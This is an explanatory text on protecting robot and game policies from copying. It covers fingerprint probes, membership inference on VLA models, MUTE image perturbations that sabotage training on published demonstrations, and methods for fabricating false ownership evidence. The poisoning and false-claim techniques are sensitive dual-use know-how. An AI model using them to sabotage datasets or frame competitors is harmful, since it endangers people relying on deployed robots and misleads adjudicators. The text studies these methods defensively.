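An owner who did not watermark a policy can still look for traits that a copy would share with the original. A suspect policy might have the same hidden weaknesses as the owner's, or reproduce the owner's recordings unusually well. An owner can also alter recordings before publishing them so that a policy trained on them fails.

### Inputs that reveal a copy

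A fingerprint test for an image classifier uses probes, inputs that get the same answer from the owner's network and its copies but a different one from independent networks. To find a probe, a program usually starts with an ordinary image and looks for the smallest change that alters the answer from the owner's network. This moves the image to that network's decision boundary, where its answer changes. Independent networks have their boundaries in different places, so the change usually doesn't affect their answers.

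A probe exactly on the boundary is fragile, because light fine-tuning can move the boundary past it. Pushing the probe further across makes it more durable, but it may then fool independent networks too. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, calculate how far to push it. They multiply the smallest change, δ, by a factor τ, which must satisfy

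1 + 2e/(c‖δ‖) < τ < m/(2L‖δ‖)

The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and e is the most a copier's modifications can shift the network's score for any answer. The rate at which the new answer gains on the old one at the boundary is c. In independent networks, m is the original answer's smallest lead, and L is the fastest rate at which the scores can change.

With ‖δ‖ = 0.5, e = 0.3, c = 4, m = 6 and L = 3, τ has to be between 1.3 and 2.0. If heavier fine-tuning raised e to 1.2, the lower limit would be 2.2, and this image could not supply a probe. The owner has to estimate e, m and L from a limited sample of networks.

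Policies are harder to fingerprint. Ordinary scenes make poor probes because good policies for the same task behave alike, as GuardVLA found. Several actions may also be equally good in one situation, so two policies can differ without either making a mistake. And a series of unrelated probe images would not resemble a real task, in which each action affects the next image.

### A fingerprint for game-playing policies

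In *FLARE*, Tekgul and Asokan (2023) present what they describe as the first fingerprint for reinforcement-learning policies. It uses a mask, a faint pattern that the auditor adds to every image for a short time. A program looks for masks that change the actions of the owner's policy but do not mislead five independent policies in the same way.

The auditor adds a mask to 40 consecutive images while the suspect policy plays a game, and gives the owner's policy the same altered images. If the two policies choose the same action at least half the time, the mask counts as a vote for copying. The auditor repeats this with up to ten masks and decides by majority vote.

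Tekgul and Asokan protected six policies for the video games Pong and MsPacman and trained 30 independent ones. The test identified every unmodified copy and flagged no independent policy as a copy. But the independent policies trained with the same algorithm as the protected policy had already been used to select the masks. The only independent policies not used in that selection were trained with other algorithms, so the experiment may have left out the hardest comparison.

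The rule for accepting a mask also looks too lenient. As printed, its formula uses only the independent policy that disagrees most with the owner's, so a mask that misled the other four could pass.

After 200 episodes of fine-tuning, the Pong copies still received nine or ten votes out of ten. In MsPacman, one copy received six votes and the other two received two and three. Tekgul and Asokan do not count these two as failures of the fingerprint, because fine-tuning had also badly damaged the copies' play. A more skilful copier might have avoided that damage, so the MsPacman results are weak evidence that the fingerprint survives fine-tuning.

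Adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small malicious changes in its input, removed the fingerprint from one Pong copy without harming its play. When the owner adversarially trained the original before making the masks, the Pong copies still received eight or nine votes after undergoing the same training.

It is unclear whether a distilled copy would inherit the fingerprint. Tekgul and Asokan tried to copy their policies with Chen and colleagues' imitation method but could not produce good copies. They also tested only games with a fixed set of actions. For continuous actions, they suggest measuring how much the suspected copy's actions differ from the original's.

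Such a test requires the auditor to alter the images the policy receives. The auditor could do this through an API, without moving a robot, but not by filming one. As with GuardVLA, the independent policies should include some that other companies fine-tuned from the same public model.

### Looking for the owner's demonstrations

If a rival steals recordings and trains its own network on them, that network may share no fingerprint with the owner's. Membership inference instead tests whether a model was trained on particular data. It relies on the fact that networks tend to fit their training examples better than similar examples they have not seen.

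Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this on OpenVLA, π0.5 and π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs actions as a series of tokens. They fine-tuned the models on half the demonstrations in each of LIBERO's four task groups (about 200 per group) and held back the other half.

Their simplest test gives the policy a recorded image and the original instruction, then compares its action â with the demonstrated action a:

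score = −Σ|âᵢ − aᵢ|

If the demonstrated action was (0.20, −0.10) and the policy outputs (0.22, −0.13), the score is −0.05. A score closer to zero suggests that the policy trained on this example. The auditor can average the scores over a whole demonstration. The auditor needs only black-box access, but must be able to submit images.

Another test, which doesn't use the demonstrated actions, measures how smoothly the policy's actions change from one recorded image to the next, since a policy may move more steadily through a demonstration it has learned. The table gives the average AUC over the four groups and, in brackets, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

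| Evidence | OpenVLA | π0-fast | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action error, one step | 0.92 (70%) | 0.97 (73%) | 0.93 (33%) |
| Action error, whole demonstration | 1.00 (100%) | 0.97 (97%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| Smoothness, whole demonstration | 1.00 (98%) | 0.61 (4%) | 0.57 (3%) |

Action error worked very well on all three models, but smoothness was useful only for OpenVLA. Peng and colleagues also tested the probabilities that models gave to the demonstrated actions. These probabilities identified single steps almost perfectly for π0-fast, but an API might not reveal them. Tests based on the models' confidence dropped to about chance performance on single steps when a generic question replaced the original instruction, so the auditor should keep the instructions with the recordings.

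A thief could not easily avoid detection by training for less time. OpenVLA's AUC for one step was 0.50 before fine-tuning and 0.80 after 1,000 fine-tuning steps, when the policy succeeded at 60% of its tasks. The AUC had risen to 0.91 by 3,000 fine-tuning steps.

Randomly switching off parts of the network while it ran lowered the AUC to 0.72 and the success rate from about 70% to 67%. This might not hide a whole demonstration. If the demonstration's steps supplied as much evidence as ten independent ones, the AUC would be back at about 0.97, according to the Gaussian formula used for the seed watermark.

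### What a match would prove

These results concern fine-tuning, in which a policy sees a few hundred demonstrations many times. Peng and colleagues did not test pretraining, because of its cost. They note that membership tests are harder to do on language models, which usually see each example only a few times. A thief who mixed stolen demonstrations into a very large pretraining set might therefore leave little trace.

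How well loss identifies training data also depends on the training method. *TrajDeleter* (2024) studied policies trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses fixed recordings with rewards, and found almost no difference in loss between recordings in the training data and other recordings. Its auditing method compares estimates of future reward instead of loss.

An owner also needs a fair comparison. If the stolen demonstrations are easier than the ones the auditor compares them with, a policy that never trained on them will score better on them too. The owner can prevent this by randomly holding back some demonstrations of each task, storing them separately and registering the split before any dispute. Suppose the auditor compares ten demonstrations from the main dataset with ten held back. If the suspect policy trained on none of them, the chance that it scores better on all ten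 from the main dataset than on any of those held back is one in 184,756.

With so few demonstrations, an AUC well above 0.5 can arise by chance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, trained a robot-arm policy on 130 demonstrations, 30 of which taught it to put a cup in the wrong place. A membership test for those 30 gave an AUC of 1.000, but policies retrained without them still averaged 0.639. Random regroupings of the recordings typically gave values between 0.24 and 0.76, so an AUC of 0.70 would have been poor evidence of theft here.

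A policy's behaviour is not a reliable guide to what it trained on, either. Li and colleagues edited the policy until it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on the real robot, and the membership test still had an AUC of 1.000. Another edit, which trained the policy to fit the 30 demonstrations worse, lowered the AUC to 0.650, close to the value for a policy that had not trained on them. But it moved the policy's behaviour further from that of a retrained one, and it did not hide the evidence on two other policies. Stronger editing made the policy fit the 30 demonstrations unusually badly, which could itself reveal the tampering to an auditor.

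As with an inherited watermark, a clear match doesn't show how the data reached the policy, so the owner would need other evidence of improper acquisition. The accused company might have bought the same recordings, or it might have copied or distilled the owner's policy without having the recordings. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* similarly points out that dataset inference, a related test for classifiers, treats any network trained on the owner's data as stolen, even if its developer trained it independently.

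### Demonstrations that spoil training

A company may want to publish demonstrations that others can use to evaluate their policies but not to train new ones. MUTE, the image-altering method from *Benchmarking Without Teaching*, is meant to make this possible.

For each image, MUTE condenses the current action and the next 49 into 24 numbers. Each number sets the strength of a faint pattern, and MUTE adds the combined patterns to about half of the image. No colour value changes by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Similar actions produce similar patterns, so a policy trained on these images can learn to predict the action from the pattern while largely ignoring the cup and the gripper. The patterns are missing when the policy controls a real robot, so the policy fails.

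A simple linear model shows why a network would rely on the patterns. Suppose the correct action has a variance of 1, and the network estimates it from the scene with error variance s and from the pattern with error variance p. The best weights for the two estimates are

scene: p/(s + p + sp)  pattern: s/(s + p + sp)

If s is 0.5 and p is 0.05, the scene gets a weight of 0.09 and the pattern 0.87. The mean squared error is 0.04 with the pattern and 0.84 without it. A network trained on the original images would have an error of 0.33. In an experiment with SmolVLA, a small open VLA, the error after 10,000 training steps was 0.031 on altered images and 0.785 on clean ones.

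A policy already trained on clean images has not learned to rely on the patterns, but they could still disturb it. MUTE therefore chooses patterns that strongly affect general image-recognition networks but only weakly affect existing policies. It puts them in the parts of each image that matter least to those policies. In the main simulated tests, the patterns changed an existing policy's average action error by at most 2%.

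| Policy and test | Success after training on original images | Success after training on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, three groups of LIBERO tasks | 74–85% | 0–7% |
| SmolVLA, RoboTwin | 78% | 17% |
| SmolVLA, Meta-World (simulated arm tasks) | 63% | 33% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO spatial tasks | 73% | 26% |
| π0, real robot handing over a cup | 90% | 0% |
| π0, real robot washing a dish | 60% | 0% |

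The protection was uneven across tasks. SmolVLA still succeeded 62% of the time on one of the ten spatial tasks, while its success rate on eight others fell to zero. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

Someone who suspects that images are protected can try to clean them. Reducing the number of colour levels raised SmolVLA's success on the spatial tasks from 7% to 30%, and converting the images to greyscale raised it to 23%. Greyscale conversion did not work against a version of MUTE that used only brightness, and the model had no successes. MUTE also assumes that the copier has no other demonstrations. A copier who could add their own clean recordings might recover more of the lost performance.

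MUTE does not protect the original recordings on the owner's servers. These have to stay unaltered if the owner wants to train on them, so an employee who copied them would get usable data.

*Benchmarking Without Teaching* warns that developers who unknowingly train on protected data may deploy unreliable policies that endanger people or property. Someone could also use the method to sabotage someone else's dataset. The paper recommends that owners label protected releases, that hosting sites track where datasets come from, and that developers test their policies on clean demonstrations.

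Developers are unlikely to deploy a policy that fails every trial. A policy that still does some tasks well, or that was trained on a mixture of clean and protected data, is more dangerous because its faults may be harder to notice. A developer who tests a policy only on held-out data from the same altered dataset would see very small errors and could wrongly conclude that the policy was ready for use.

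### Fabricated evidence

A dishonest company could use ownership tests to accuse an innocent competitor. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* describes an accuser who trains several networks and searches for small image changes that fool all of them. These changes often also fool networks the accuser has never seen. The accuser then presents the altered images as a secret fingerprint or watermark.

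The researchers tried this on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service. Under the rules they set for the trigger-image watermark of Adi and colleagues, a match on 42% of 100 images was enough for an accusation, and the strictest rule required 59%. Their false evidence matched on 68% of the images. Making the images took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the accuser's own networks.

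Another trick can make independent models look like copies when a fingerprint compares two models' outputs. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) altered images to make them unusually easy to classify, so that any good classifier would give the same confident answer. With one fingerprinting method, this reduced the average distance between independent models and the accuser's model from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the independent models were, on average, closer to the accuser's model than the real copies were. The trick could be even easier with policies, since an accuser might choose only scenes in which any competent driving policy would brake.

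As with watermark keys, registering dated probes with a trusted third party stops an accuser from tailoring them to a competitor's existing model. If two companies claim the same model, the earlier registration can also settle the dispute. But registration doesn't stop an accuser from submitting probes that will match almost any future model. An innocent developer would gain little by registering its own model later, because the accuser's registration would be older.

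To guard against this, Tekgul and Asokan propose that a judge try the probes on independent models and reject them if they flag those models too. They also propose a limit on how strong a mask may be. In their tests with the normal limit, a dishonest accuser succeeded against one of six policies.

Shao and colleagues make false claims harder by requiring the probes to produce a particular signature, a list of numbers that are each −1 or 1. If the signature has 32 numbers and an innocent model has a one-half chance of matching each, its chance of matching at least 28 is about one in 100,000. An accuser could still try to make probes that produce the signature in many models, but no false claim succeeded in the researchers' tests on image classifiers. The method also identified every copy and flagged no independent model.

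A registry could go further and choose the secret itself. In *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a method for language models, a registration authority gives the owner a random key and selects the test messages. The owner trains the model to decode messages encrypted with that key, and only the judge may run the test. An accuser therefore cannot search for test messages that suit their case. The owner has to train the model this way before releasing it, so the method is a watermark and cannot help with a policy already in use.

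Membership tests need a similar safeguard, because a dishonest owner could put easy demonstrations in the group that a competitor supposedly stole and difficult ones in the group held back. If the registry assigns demonstrations to the two groups at random, the owner can't arrange the result in advance.
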